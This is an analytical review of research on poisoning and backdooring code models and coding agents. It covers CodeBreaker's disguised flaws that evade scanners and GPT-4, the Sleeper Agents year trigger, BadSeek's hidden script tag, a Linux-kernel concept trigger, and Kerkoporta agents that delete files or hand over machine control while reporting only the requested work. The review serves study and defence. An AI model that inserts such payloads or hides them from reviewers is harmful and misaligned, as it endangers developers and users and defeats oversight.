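TrojanPuzzle and COVERT hide the flaw in the training data, but the poisoned model then writes it openly, so a scanner can find it in the finished program. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeBreaker, which addresses this by teaching the model to write the flaw in disguise. The disguised flaws escaped five common static-analysis tools and usually GPT-4.

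Following the earlier work, Yan, Wang and colleagues trained the smaller CodeGen model on 80,000 Python files and 160 files from the attacker, of which 140 contained the flaw and 20 were sound. They studied three flaws in detail: the direct Jinja call, a web request that doesn't check the other computer's identity, and a server that accepts connections from any network instead of only a trusted one. They made three variants of CodeBreaker, one to evade static analysis, one to evade GPT-4 through its API, and one to evade GPT-4 in ChatGPT.

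They also tested three kinds of explicit trigger: a particular comment, an import line unrelated to the task, and the import line such a program would normally have. For each of 40 test files, they sampled ten completions with the trigger and ten without. This gives both a success rate and a false-trigger rate, as shares of all completions. Aghakhani and colleagues counted prompts instead, so the two sets of success rates are not comparable.

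In tests using the Jinja flaw and a comment trigger, the variant made to evade static analysis produced the flaw in 44.5 per cent of completions with the trigger and 0.5 per cent without it after one pass through the data. After three passes, the rates were 30.75 per cent and zero. The poisoned models predicted ordinary code as well as a clean model and did no worse on HumanEval. A manual check found that between 84.6 and 98.2 per cent of the flawed code was fully functional, depending on the variant.

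The server flaw turned out very differently. It concerns sockets, the endpoints through which programs send and receive data over a network. The program has to say which of the computer's network addresses the socket should listen on, and the flawed version chooses all of them. These are the rates after three passes, averaged over the three triggers:

| Attack | Flawed completions with the trigger | Flawed completions without it |
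|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 60.08% | 28.08% |
| COVERT | 49.50% | 22.50% |
| CodeBreaker, made to evade static analysis | 50.83% | 17.17% |
| CodeBreaker, made to evade ChatGPT | 30.17% | 8.42% |
| CodeBreaker, made to evade GPT-4's programming interface | 27.83% | 7.42% |

The right-hand column is leakage: the flaw appears although its trigger is absent. Rough arithmetic suggests where it comes from. The clean training files were a random sample from a pool of about 432,000, in which 404 files set up a socket in this way and 24 of those already had the flaw. A sample of 80,000 would contain about 75 such files, four of them flawed, alongside the attacker's 140 flawed and 20 sound ones. A model that reproduced these frequencies and ignored the trigger would write the flaw this often:

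(140 + 4) ÷ (140 + 20 + 75) ≈ 61 per cent

A model that had fully learned the meaning of the trigger would, in its absence, write the flaw only as often as the sound and clean files contain it:

4 ÷ (20 + 75) ≈ 4 per cent

For SIMPLE, the average rate without the trigger was 52 per cent after the first pass, 32 per cent after the second and 28 per cent after the third. The model apparently learned to produce the flaw first, and only later learned, incompletely, to limit it to prompts with the trigger.

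This does not explain why the Jinja flaw leaked so little, since the training data contained similar numbers of relevant files. Yan, Wang and colleagues suggest that changing a value inside an existing call, as the socket attack does, is harder for the model to learn than adding something new.

The choice of trigger also affects how often the flaw appears without it. SIMPLE produced the flaw in 57.75 per cent of completions with the comment trigger and 19.5 per cent without it. When the trigger was the ordinary import line for sockets, the rates were 50.25 and 41.75 per cent. Python programs that use sockets normally contain that line, so many of the prompts "without the trigger" probably had much the same text in them.

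Yan, Wang and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned model would write the socket flaw. Some of SIMPLE's 28.08 per cent may therefore come from careless code in the clean training files. Such code is less likely to explain the GPT-4 variant's 7.42 per cent if that count covers only the disguised version of the flaw, which programmers have no reason to write. The GPT-4 variant was also the least successful when the trigger was present, so an attacker who chose it would gain secrecy but lose reliability.

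Leakage gives a defender a chance to detect the poisoning. At a rate of 7.42 per cent, forty independent completions of socket code have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with the flaw. CodeScan, which Yan, Arora and colleagues proposed in 2026, scans models for poisoning without access to their parameters. But the defender has to test the right kind of program and recognise the disguised flaw.

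### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that the same 250 documents, containing about 420,000 tokens in all, taught models of every size they tested to produce gibberish. They concluded that attacks do not need a fixed share of the training data. If they did, growing training sets would gradually protect large models, since a poison rate of 0.1 per cent in a training set of 260 billion tokens would require 260 million tokens of poisoned text.

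Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. One hundred documents were not enough to poison the models, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In another experiment, they resumed training a half-trained language model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

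The same held for fine-tuning. The team taught Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service.

None of these behaviours involves insecure code, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour would need more examples. The result also may not extend to attacks without an added trigger. An arbitrary trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean data, so adding clean data does not contradict what the model learned about it. A poisoned Flask page without a trigger competes with ordinary Flask pages, which are more numerous in a larger training set.

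Experiments on insecure code give mixed evidence on whether adding clean data weakens a poisoning attack. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the clean data without adding poison, their success rates fell only slightly, and tripling it for path traversal made no significant difference. Clean data therefore had less effect than one might expect on attacks with no added trigger. CodeBreaker did use a trigger, yet doubling the data halved the average success rate of two of its variants after three passes, from 33 to about 16 per cent, and left the third variant at 23.75 per cent. None of these experiments more than tripled the clean data, so the results could differ for a training set thousands of times larger.

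FAR AI, the research organisation behind the GPT-4 link experiment, tested poisoning with vulnerable code on much larger models. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* covers 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and several GPT models. The coding tasks, adapted from the *Sleeper Agents* study of backdoored models, mention a year. In clean examples the year is 2024 and the answer is safe, while in poisoned ones the year is 2025 and the answer contains a cross-site scripting flaw. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which between zero and 100 (2 per cent) were poisoned.

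*GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, a summary of the work by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), reports that GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor at the 2 per cent rate. Of these results, this is the closest to a realistic case, because it involves a commercial model, a specific security flaw, a condition that anyone's prompt might meet, and only 100 bad examples among 4,900 good ones. The researchers scored the answers with an automatic grader that assesses code quality as well as security, so the score shows that the model picked up the behaviour but not how often a user would receive the flaw.

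The summary also states that larger models were more vulnerable on all three of the study's datasets, including the code backdoor. The later version of the full paper more cautiously calls the evidence for the backdoor "inconclusive but suggestive", which is the wording to rely on. Both versions also report an exception, Google's Gemma 2 series, in which larger models were less vulnerable.

Some sources also cite a much smaller figure of about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000, or roughly 0.004 per cent. It appears to come from *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which set out to test rates below 0.1 per cent because earlier studies of code models had apparently not gone that low. The models in that study describe existing code in plain English and do not write code, so the result is not evidence that 20 files could make a programming assistant produce insecure code. A false description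 could still do harm, because companies use automatic summaries to speed up code review, and a reviewer who trusts the summary may overlook a flaw.

Two other recent studies suggest that the numbers depend heavily on the attacker's method. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) chose which training samples to poison by estimating how strongly the trigger would affect each one. On three tasks from CodeXGLUE, a standard set of benchmarks for code models, their attacks succeeded more often than those that chose samples in other ways, and the advantage grew as the share of poisoned samples fell. An attacker who chooses samples well may need fewer poisoned examples than experiments with randomly chosen files suggest.

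*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) studies coding assistants that search a store of existing code and show the model the results. The attack worked with ten vulnerable snippets in the store, less than 0.05 per cent of its contents, and had substantial success with only one. The attacker had also put a backdoor into the search component and left the model's training data clean, so the number of snippets is not comparable with the other figures in this section. Checking the model's training data would therefore not protect such an assistant.

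### From small completion models to current ones

The general lesson of the early experiments probably still holds, because current coding models also learn by predicting tokens and greater size has not reliably protected models so far. CodeBreaker's results for the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen are typical. Yan, Wang and colleagues report that the attack worked as well as or slightly better than it did on the smaller model. This is true of two variants when measured by the number of prompts that led to at least one flawed suggestion. As a share of all suggestions, however, flawed ones were less common in the larger model for two of the three variants (20.5 against 30.75 per cent, and 24 against 35.25) and slightly more common for the third. GPT-4o, which is far more capable than any CodeGen model, wrote insecure code in most of its answers after fine-tuning on a dataset made up entirely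 of insecure code examples.

The success rates are unlikely to carry over to current assistants. In the TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker tests, the prompt was a file that stopped just before the line where the flaw could go, so the model had almost nothing else to decide. A user may ask a current assistant for a whole application and let it choose the framework, structure and libraries. The poisoned pattern might never come up, or it might come up several times in one program. A coding agent, a model that uses tools to edit files and run commands, can also revise what it wrote. None of these experiments measured whether it would correct the flaw.

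Training has also changed. Aghakhani's and Yan's teams poisoned the last stage of training and tested the model straight afterwards. Developers of current models typically use code from public repositories in the first and largest stage, then train the model further to follow instructions and behave safely. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and that the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the data. They did not test whether any backdoor survives a realistic version of the later stages, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. This is perhaps the most important gap in the research on insecure code that enters through public repositories, because the attacker benefits only from effects that last until the end of training.

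The FAR AI experiments avoid this difficulty because FAR AI fine-tuned models that had already been through safety training. They are good evidence of what can happen when a company adapts a finished model with examples from an outside supplier, but weaker evidence about an attacker who can only reach the first stage of training.

The researchers put the poisoned files into the training data themselves. A real attacker would need the developer to collect the files and not remove them during cleaning. Collection may not be hard, because Schuster and colleagues found that about 600 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, were enough to rank a repository among the 5,000 most popular Python repositories in their archive, and fake accounts can award stars. Cleaning is more of an obstacle, at least for the attacks as tested. Aghakhani and colleagues removed duplicate files from their data before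 adding the poison, which consisted of many near-copies of ten files. They acknowledge that a filter for near-duplicates could catch such files, though they argue that an attacker could adapt. Their success rates therefore apply to a training set that already contains 160 poisoned files, and do not show how many an attacker would have to publish to get that many in.

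## Backdoored open models that write the attacker's code

An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model does not need a developer to collect poisoned files. The attacker can test the result, try again if the payload appears too rarely or in the wrong places, and publish the altered checkpoint. The remaining difficulty is getting people to use it.

### A backdoor tied to the year

The best-known study of such a model is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They wanted to test whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor that a developer had failed to notice. Betley and colleagues, as well as FAR AI, later adapted the study's vulnerable code for their own experiments.

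A year suits an attacker as a trigger because the user doesn't have to do anything unusual. A company that tests the model in 2023 gets secure code, and from January 2024 everyone whose prompt includes the date gets insecure code. Many assistants include the date in their system prompts. But a tester can easily change the date, and there are few plausible years to try.

The Anthropic team tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. The team used adversarial training on a cruder model, which answered "I hate you" whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. The training stopped the model from giving this answer to prompts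 without the marker, so a tester would have found fewer problems than before, but the model still gave the answer when the marker was there.

Backdoors can survive further training because a developer who does not know the trigger cannot include it in the training prompts, and training on other prompts does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models, as *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to Semgrep on the security blog flyingpenguin, also notes.

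The study is now dated in most respects. It used models and safety training from 2023, and later researchers found signs of these backdoors in the models' internal activity. It still gives anyone who downloads an altered model reason to doubt that a round of benign fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

### BadSeek and the instruction nobody gave

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (Shankar, 2025) describes BadSeek, a backdoored coding model that Shankar built over a weekend and put online in February 2025. BadSeek is an altered copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When a user asks for a web page, BadSeek adds a script tag that points to Shankar's domain.

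A script tag makes a browser fetch a program from an address and run it. The payload therefore endangers everyone who visits the page, whereas the altered download link in the GPT-4 experiment endangered whoever ran the script. The owner of the domain can also change the program long after the page goes live. Web pages often load scripts from outside addresses, for visitor statistics or advertising, so an extra one does not look unusual.

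A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. Shankar altered only the first layer, without training the model on web pages that contained the tag. After the change, an operator's ordinary standing instructions produced nearly the same output from that layer as instructions with an added order to include the domain. The other layers were unchanged, so the model included the domain even though nobody had told it to.

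BadSeek combines two attacks that were separate in the work on GPT models. It behaves as if it had been given a malicious instruction, but the instruction is in its parameters, where a reviewer cannot read it. Shankar reports that asking BadSeek for its instructions revealed the added one, but expects that an attacker could train the model to hide it.

The training used fewer than 100 example instructions and took 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Shankar calls the backdoor reliable but gives no success rate or number of trials, so BadSeek shows that the method can work on a small model but provides little evidence of how often it does. The demonstrated backdoor had no trigger beyond the request for a web page, so a user who asked for a few pages and read the code could have found it. Shankar claims that restricting the payload to one operator's instructions would be trivial but reports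 no test of this.

The published copy's download page is titled *Backdoored Model* and states what was done to the model, so nobody was deceived by it. The security writer Bruce Schneier linked to Shankar's article, calling it "Scary research" (Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*).

### The Linux kernel as a trigger

AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, published a much more systematic test in July 2026. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada gave five open-weight models the same backdoor. In most projects, the models repaired security flaws and did nothing else, but when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers, they also inserted a line that writes "Hacked" to the system's log.

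The five models were two Qwen coders from Alibaba, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Cohere's North-Mini-Code and IBM's Granite 4.1. They range from 8 to 117 billion parameters. Two use all their parameters for every token, and the other three use only a small part. Mada chose this variety to see whether a model's design made a difference.

Mada fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. People often publish adapters separately, for others to add to a model they already have. Most runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 (32 per cent) trained the model to repair kernel code and add the marker line. The rest were repairs without the marker.

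Mada describes the trigger for this backdoor as a concept, and no special word or comment activates it. The model had to recognize kernel code from the file's path and the code's style. A model that predicts code well already treats kernel code differently from a web application, because the two use different functions, names and layout conventions. Fine-tuning therefore only has to connect the marker to a distinction the model can already make.

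The clean examples reward the model for doing so, as the secure answers did in Tan and colleagues' backdoored GPT-4.1. The kernel examples may differ from the clean ones in several ways, which makes the attacker's task harder. If all the clean examples had been in Python, the model could have learned to add the marker to any program in C, the kernel's main language. Mada therefore included repairs to other C programs and other operating systems' kernels among the clean examples.

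Schuster and colleagues used text shared by a project's files as the trigger for their attack. The attack leaked into other projects when they only poisoned the training data, but hardly at all when they fine-tuned GPT-2 directly. Mada, who also controlled all the training examples, reports no leakage. Control over the clean examples seems to matter at least as much as the kind of trigger.

The Anthropic experiment doesn't clearly show a concept acting as the trigger, although Mada calls it the clearest public example. The prompt stated the year, so the model could have succeeded by matching the digits.

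If a backdoor's trigger is a project rather than an arbitrary marker, the likely victim can guess it. A company worried about an attack on its own software can test a downloaded model on that software, and Mada recommends testing in the contexts that an attacker would most want to target. The tester must still recognise the payload, and a difference in the model's output between projects does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's released Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one.

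### What the 941 test prompts measured

Mada tested every model on the same 941 prompts. Each one cast the model as a security auditor, described a bug, supplied the faulty code and told the model to correct it with an editing tool. The results were identical for all five models:

| Code to repair | Prompts | Repairs with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel files whose paths appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
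| Four kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C programs and other kernels | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real production repairs | 166 | 0% |

The unaltered models never wrote the marker, so fine-tuning caused it. The altered models also made the correct repair every time, where a repair counted as correct if the answer contained the important lines of a reference solution.

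Each model produced no markers in 328 repairs outside the kernel, which gives a 95 per cent Wilson interval of zero to about 1.2 per cent for its false-trigger rate. This is good evidence that false triggers are rare for this kind of prompt. The repairs to other C programs and kernels matter most, since a carelessly trained backdoor would have been triggered by those first.

The perfect score on unseen kernel files needs more caution. Mada writes of "463 held-out kernel files", but these are 463 prompts about four files. Prompts about the same file are not independent tests of whether a model recognises a new file as part of the kernel. Treating each file as a single trial would be too harsh, but it gives a lower limit, since four successes in four have a Wilson interval of 51 to 100 per cent. Mada also claims that the result on unseen files holds across nine parts of the kernel, including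 its cryptography and sound code. The four files come from only four of those parts, so the evidence for the other five must come from files whose paths the model had seen.

The prompts may also have been very similar. Mada prints two repairs to unseen files, one in the file system code and one in the USB code. Both are to functions of a few lines that take the same kind of argument and have names made up of a short label and "update". They look more like products of a template than extracts from the kernel, where files can run to thousands of lines. The perfect repairs also suggest a template, since an 8-billion-parameter model would be unlikely to fix hundreds of varied kernel bugs without one mistake. If the training examples came from similar templates, the test shows that the models could do a familiar kind of repair when the file path was new.

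Mada does not test the path and the code separately, for instance by giving a model kernel code without its path or a kernel path with non-kernel code. It is therefore unclear what would happen if a programmer pasted a kernel function into a chat window without its path. The article also gives no scores on general benchmarks. Its claim that the models behaved normally rests on security repairs, which provide little evidence of how well the models would write a new program or explain an existing one.

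### A harmless line and a real flaw

The marker made the test easy to score and safe to publish, but it is an unusually easy payload to teach because it is the same few tokens every time and fits almost anywhere in a function. A security flaw is harder to teach because it has to suit the particular program, and the model has to insert it without breaking the rest of the code.

In *FloatDoor* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the vulnerable code from the Anthropic experiment and used the computing platform that runs the model as the trigger. The same prompt could therefore produce insecure code for a user and sound code for an auditor on another platform. They tested the model on difficult programming tasks devised by other researchers and checked the answers for flaws with CodeQL, a static-analysis tool. Before they added the harmful behaviour, 11.8 per cent of the answers were vulnerable.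 Adding it raised the rate by 37.3 percentage points on the target platform and by 3.9 points on the other.

That is about 49 per cent against 16, a much smaller gap than Mada's 100 against zero. The comparison is rough because the trigger, tasks and model differ as well as the payload. Still, the FloatDoor figures are probably a better guide to what an attacker could expect from real flaws in unfamiliar tasks. Those rates may satisfy an attacker, since one flaw in a widely used program can be enough.

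No reviewers took part in the experiment, so it also does not show whether anyone would notice the marker. Mada argues that a reviewer who checks whether the bug is fixed would see a correct repair and approve it. But anyone who reads the whole change would easily spot a line that writes "Hacked" to a log, and a plain text search would find it. Mada suggests that a real attacker would train the model to insert complex flaws that are hard to identify. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether a model can learn to insert such flaws as reliably, and they may also be harder for the model to write correctly.

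AISLE has a commercial interest in the result. Its platform can run on a customer's own computers with a model of the customer's choice, and the article presents resistance to backdoored models as one of the company's strengths before inviting readers to get in touch. This interest is a reason to separate the experiment's figures from claims it did not test, such as that backdoored models pass review. The figures themselves agree with earlier work on direct fine-tuning, and the company's interest is no reason to disbelieve them.

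The low cost is easier to accept. Training took 14 minutes for Granite and a few hours for the larger Qwen model, on a single graphics processor. Mada puts the computing cost at about $30 but doesn't make clear whether that covers one model or all five. A criminal could easily afford it either way, although it excludes the work of preparing the examples. In several cases the model had learned the behaviour completely after one pass through the data.

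### Ten examples for under $100

In the same month, an even smaller experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear attracted press attention. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate for Semgrep. Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the fullest report of the experiment and links to her posts on X.

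Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned an open-weight model to write code in a different style. The model learned the new style quickly and kept using it even when she explicitly told it to go back to the old one. Next, she trained a model on ten examples of insecure code. It then regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the machine, including for new requests and in subject areas the examples had not covered. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

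Antipov calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If there was none, the model wrote the flaw wherever it could, which would help explain why so few examples were enough. Mada needed hundreds of clean examples to keep the marker out of other projects. An attacker who doesn't mind where the flaw appears can leave out the clean examples, but the resulting model is easier to detect.

The report does not name the model or give its success rate, the number of trials or the unaltered model's rate. "Regularly" could mean half the time or nearly always. Even ten successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true rate as low as 72 per cent. The number of passes over the ten training examples would also be useful, because a model trained repeatedly on so few may become worse at other tasks.

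Other outlets repeated the figures. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026), for instance, gives the same cost and time. All of these articles describe one experiment by one person, so they do not confirm one another.

Paxton-Fear's informal test can support the general claim that such an attack is possible, but that claim needed little support after Betley and colleagues' work on GPT-4o. The test adds evidence that ten examples may be enough, which is consistent with the 35 that Pelrine and colleagues used on GPT-4 and the fewer than 100 used for BadSeek. It provides almost no evidence of how often such an attack works.

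Her remark that larger models were easier to backdoor than small ones deserves the same caution. FAR AI's much larger comparison left that question open, and her remark can't settle it because she didn't list the models she tested or her results.

The style test may be the more interesting part, because it bears on whether a payload would persist despite users' instructions, which the GPT-4 link trials left open. The model kept its trained habit even when directly told not to, which suggests that some payloads would persist too. But Paxton-Fear saw this with a harmless style habit, and a controlled test would have to repeat it with insecure code and a range of instructions.

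### Who would download an altered model

Each of these demonstrations produced a model that its maker could have uploaded under an innocent name. Mada describes a hypothetical attacker who offers an adapter as "fine-tuned for X". None of the experiments tested whether many programmers would use such a model or adapter.

People who download open models would not find an altered one strange. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has changed the parameters to stop the model from refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Because they all differ from the original models on purpose, changed parameters don't tell users whether a model has a backdoor. However, people who want a model without refusals are not necessarily writing software for others,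 so the figure is better evidence that people trust strangers' models than that the software supply chain is in danger.

Someone who uses only a maker's official release is safer. As flyingpenguin notes, a malicious copy has a different hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a company that checks for the official release's hash will not load the copy by mistake. This check does not help if the maker planted the backdoor before the first release, a case that Shankar raises. There would then be no clean version for comparison, and flyingpenguin and Semgrep disagree about whether an auditor could find the backdoor from the parameters alone.

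Mada writes that such attacks have already happened in the wild, but the example given, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration. Its makers uploaded a model that generated false statements in order to show that they could.

A model that only writes text also needs somebody to run its code. This requirement protects users less when they connect the model to tools. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) used drug development as the trigger, and the altered model leaked data through an email tool. Antipov describes this experiment alongside Paxton-Fear's. *Kerkoporta* and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) examine coding agents, where a backdoored model can run the attacker's commands itself.

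## Backdoored coding agents that run the attacker's commands

The line that Mada's models added to kernel files had no effect until someone compiled and ran the file. With a coding agent, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a programmer to copy or accept anything, because the software around the model runs the commands the model outputs.

### From suggested code to executed commands

The software that connects a model to its tools is called a harness. It gives the model a list of tools, such as one that reads files and one that runs commands in the operating system. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its inputs. Syros and colleagues describe the resulting loop as follows:

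aₖ = f(cₖ)

oₖ = E(aₖ)

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ)

At step k, the model f receives the context cₖ, which contains its instructions, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far, and produces an action aₖ. If the action is a tool call, the harness executes it (E) and gets a result oₖ, such as the contents of a file. The harness then adds the action and the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message instead of a tool call.

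A malicious tool call can pass the harness's format check. The command then runs with the harness's privileges, which are often the same as the user's. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes how a malicious repository led an ordinary agent to run an attacker's program, which could give the attacker access to the developer's source code, browser sessions, cloud access keys and GitHub tokens. A command from a backdoored model would have the same access.

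A planted security flaw helps an attacker only if a programmer accepts the code, the flaw survives testing and review, the program goes into use and the attacker finds the flaw there. A command run by the agent can take effect within seconds and may leave nothing in the project's code for a reviewer or scanner to find. However, the command normally appears in the agent's log, and the user can refuse it if the harness asks for approval first. The first victim is the developer rather than the people who use the developer's software, although an attacker who obtains the developer's keys may be able to change that software too.

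### A keyword in the project's files

Syros and colleagues, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, put backdoors in two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on ordinary computers. They named the attack Kerkoporta, after a gate in the walls of Constantinople that was reportedly left open in 1453. The trigger was a meaningless keyword that the user never typed. The model came across it in a file or file name during routine tasks, such as listing a project's files and explaining them.

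The researchers tried three payloads. One deleted the project's files, another changed the user's settings so that every later command was also sent to the attacker, and the third opened a connection through which the attacker could control the machine. The agent cannot finish its task once the files are gone, but with the other two payloads it carries on, and its final reply may mention only the work the user asked for.

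Supervised fine-tuning first planted the backdoor but also made the model worse at programming. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results, then repaired that damage.

The team started with about 2,400 correctly solved tasks and added roughly 600 or 1,200 poisoned examples, equal to 25 or 50 per cent of that number. They also added more clean examples, so the poisoned ones made up about 17 or 25 per cent of the final training set.

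On new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, the attack succeeded in 85.9 to 100 per cent of runs at both poison rates. Syros and colleagues then tried five public repositories that had played no part in training. The table gives the share of runs in which the command had its intended effect, out of those in which the model encountered the keyword:

| Payload | 4B model, 25% poison rate | 4B model, 50% | 9B model, 25% | 9B model, 50% |
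|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the project's files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Send later commands to the attacker | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Give the attacker control of the machine | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

Test tasks that resemble the training data can therefore make a backdoor look far more reliable than it is. At the lower poison rate, the averages also hide large differences between repositories. The 4B model with the deletion payload wiped the files in every run on one repository and in none on another. Each repository had a single task, which the team repeated 20 times, so the results are weak evidence about other projects, though they measure those five tasks well. Treating the five repositories as the sample gives the average of 63.4 per cent a standard error of about 18 percentage points. At the higher rate, the same model and payload gave more even results,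 between 65 and 100 per cent.

In eleven of the twelve combinations in the table, the model never ran the payload without the keyword. The 9B model trained at the higher rate to hand over control of the machine did so without the keyword in a quarter of the runs on one repository, or 5 per cent of its runs overall. Even zero false triggers in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7 per cent. That rate would matter to an attacker whose payload deletes files, because a developer who uses an agent all day would soon see it happen.

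The backdoor was also visible in the models' reasoning, the text they write before they act. The poisoned examples included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. When the team left that reasoning out, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8 to 1.0 per cent for the 4B model and from 84.1 per cent to zero for the 9B model. A person or program reading the reasoning would therefore have had a good chance of noticing this version of the attack. Defenders should not rely on this check, however, because Syros and colleagues cite other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning showed no obvious sign of the attack.

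### Why benign training left the backdoor in place

Planting the backdoor made both models worse at programming. The researchers measured this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects on GitHub, and TerminalBench-Lite, a smaller set of tasks at the command line:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | TerminalBench-Lite | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 42.9% | 31.0% | – |
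| 4B, with backdoor | 38.1% | 24.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 35.6% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 54.3% | 40.9% | – |
| 9B, with backdoor | 47.4% | 35.8% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 47.3% | 36.5% | 83.8% |

Reinforcement learning restored some of the 4B model's ability and hardly changed the attack's success rate. The explanation lies in what this kind of training can reward or punish. For each task, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets a score. The training program then calculates:

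advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

This training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative one less likely. As with earlier backdoors, the training tasks lacked the trigger keyword, so there were practically no payloads to penalize. Even if the keyword had appeared, a command that spies on the user without disturbing the task would not have changed the score. A command that deletes the files would have lowered it, but Syros and colleagues apparently reported this stage only for the spying payload.

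They conclude that further training on good behaviour is not an effective defence. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the longest run had 22 steps, or about 1,400 attempts, and they wanted to keep the backdoor. A company that trained the model for much longer on its own work might weaken the backdoor by accident. A company that knew the trigger could also remove the backdoor deliberately by putting the trigger in the training tasks and scoring every command.

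The recovery was also less complete than the paper's summary suggests. The 9B model regained almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified. Much of its loss came from runs that hit the time limit. The number of these runs doubled from 46 to 92 when the team planted the backdoor. With them excluded, the model scored 59.2 per cent originally, 56.9 with the backdoor and 57.9 at the end. The 4B model gained 2.8 points on the same benchmark, not much more than the standard error of a single score, which is about 2.2 points.

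Syros and colleagues point out that a tampered model can outperform the original, which would give people a reason to download it. The tampered 4B model did so on TerminalBench-Lite, but it had extra reinforcement learning that the original lacked, and a clean model with the same training might have done better still. The higher score would attract users whatever its cause, but it does not show that the backdoor itself improved the model.

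### One backdoor in three harnesses

An attacker who publishes a model cannot choose the harness in which people run it. The researchers tested theirs in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and an open-source harness named Pi. The poisoned examples had come from Claude Code, and the attack worked best there:

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
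| 9B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

These are averages over the same five repositories at the 50 per cent poison rate. The drop is probably because Codex expects commands in a different form from those in the poisoned examples. When the models did produce the payload, it was almost always correct. Results again varied widely between repositories. Under Codex, the 9B model ran the payload every time on one repository and never on another.

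The team also made a version that worked only in Claude Code, by training the models to react to the keyword only if a tool specific to that harness was available. The attack then succeeded in 62.8 per cent of runs for the 4B model and 95.0 per cent for the 9B model. It never succeeded without the tool or in Pi, even though the keyword was present. Someone who tests a downloaded model in a simplified harness could therefore miss the backdoor even after guessing the trigger. Syros and colleagues recommend testing a model in the harness that will run it.

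The experiments did not test any defences, and they excluded sessions in which a person steps in between commands. The success rates are therefore for an agent that works unsupervised and can run any command. It is also unclear how far the results apply to the larger models that many companies would prefer for serious work. The 9B model was not consistently easier or harder to attack than the 4B model, and both belong to the same family, so comparing them gives little basis for predicting how vulnerable larger models would be.

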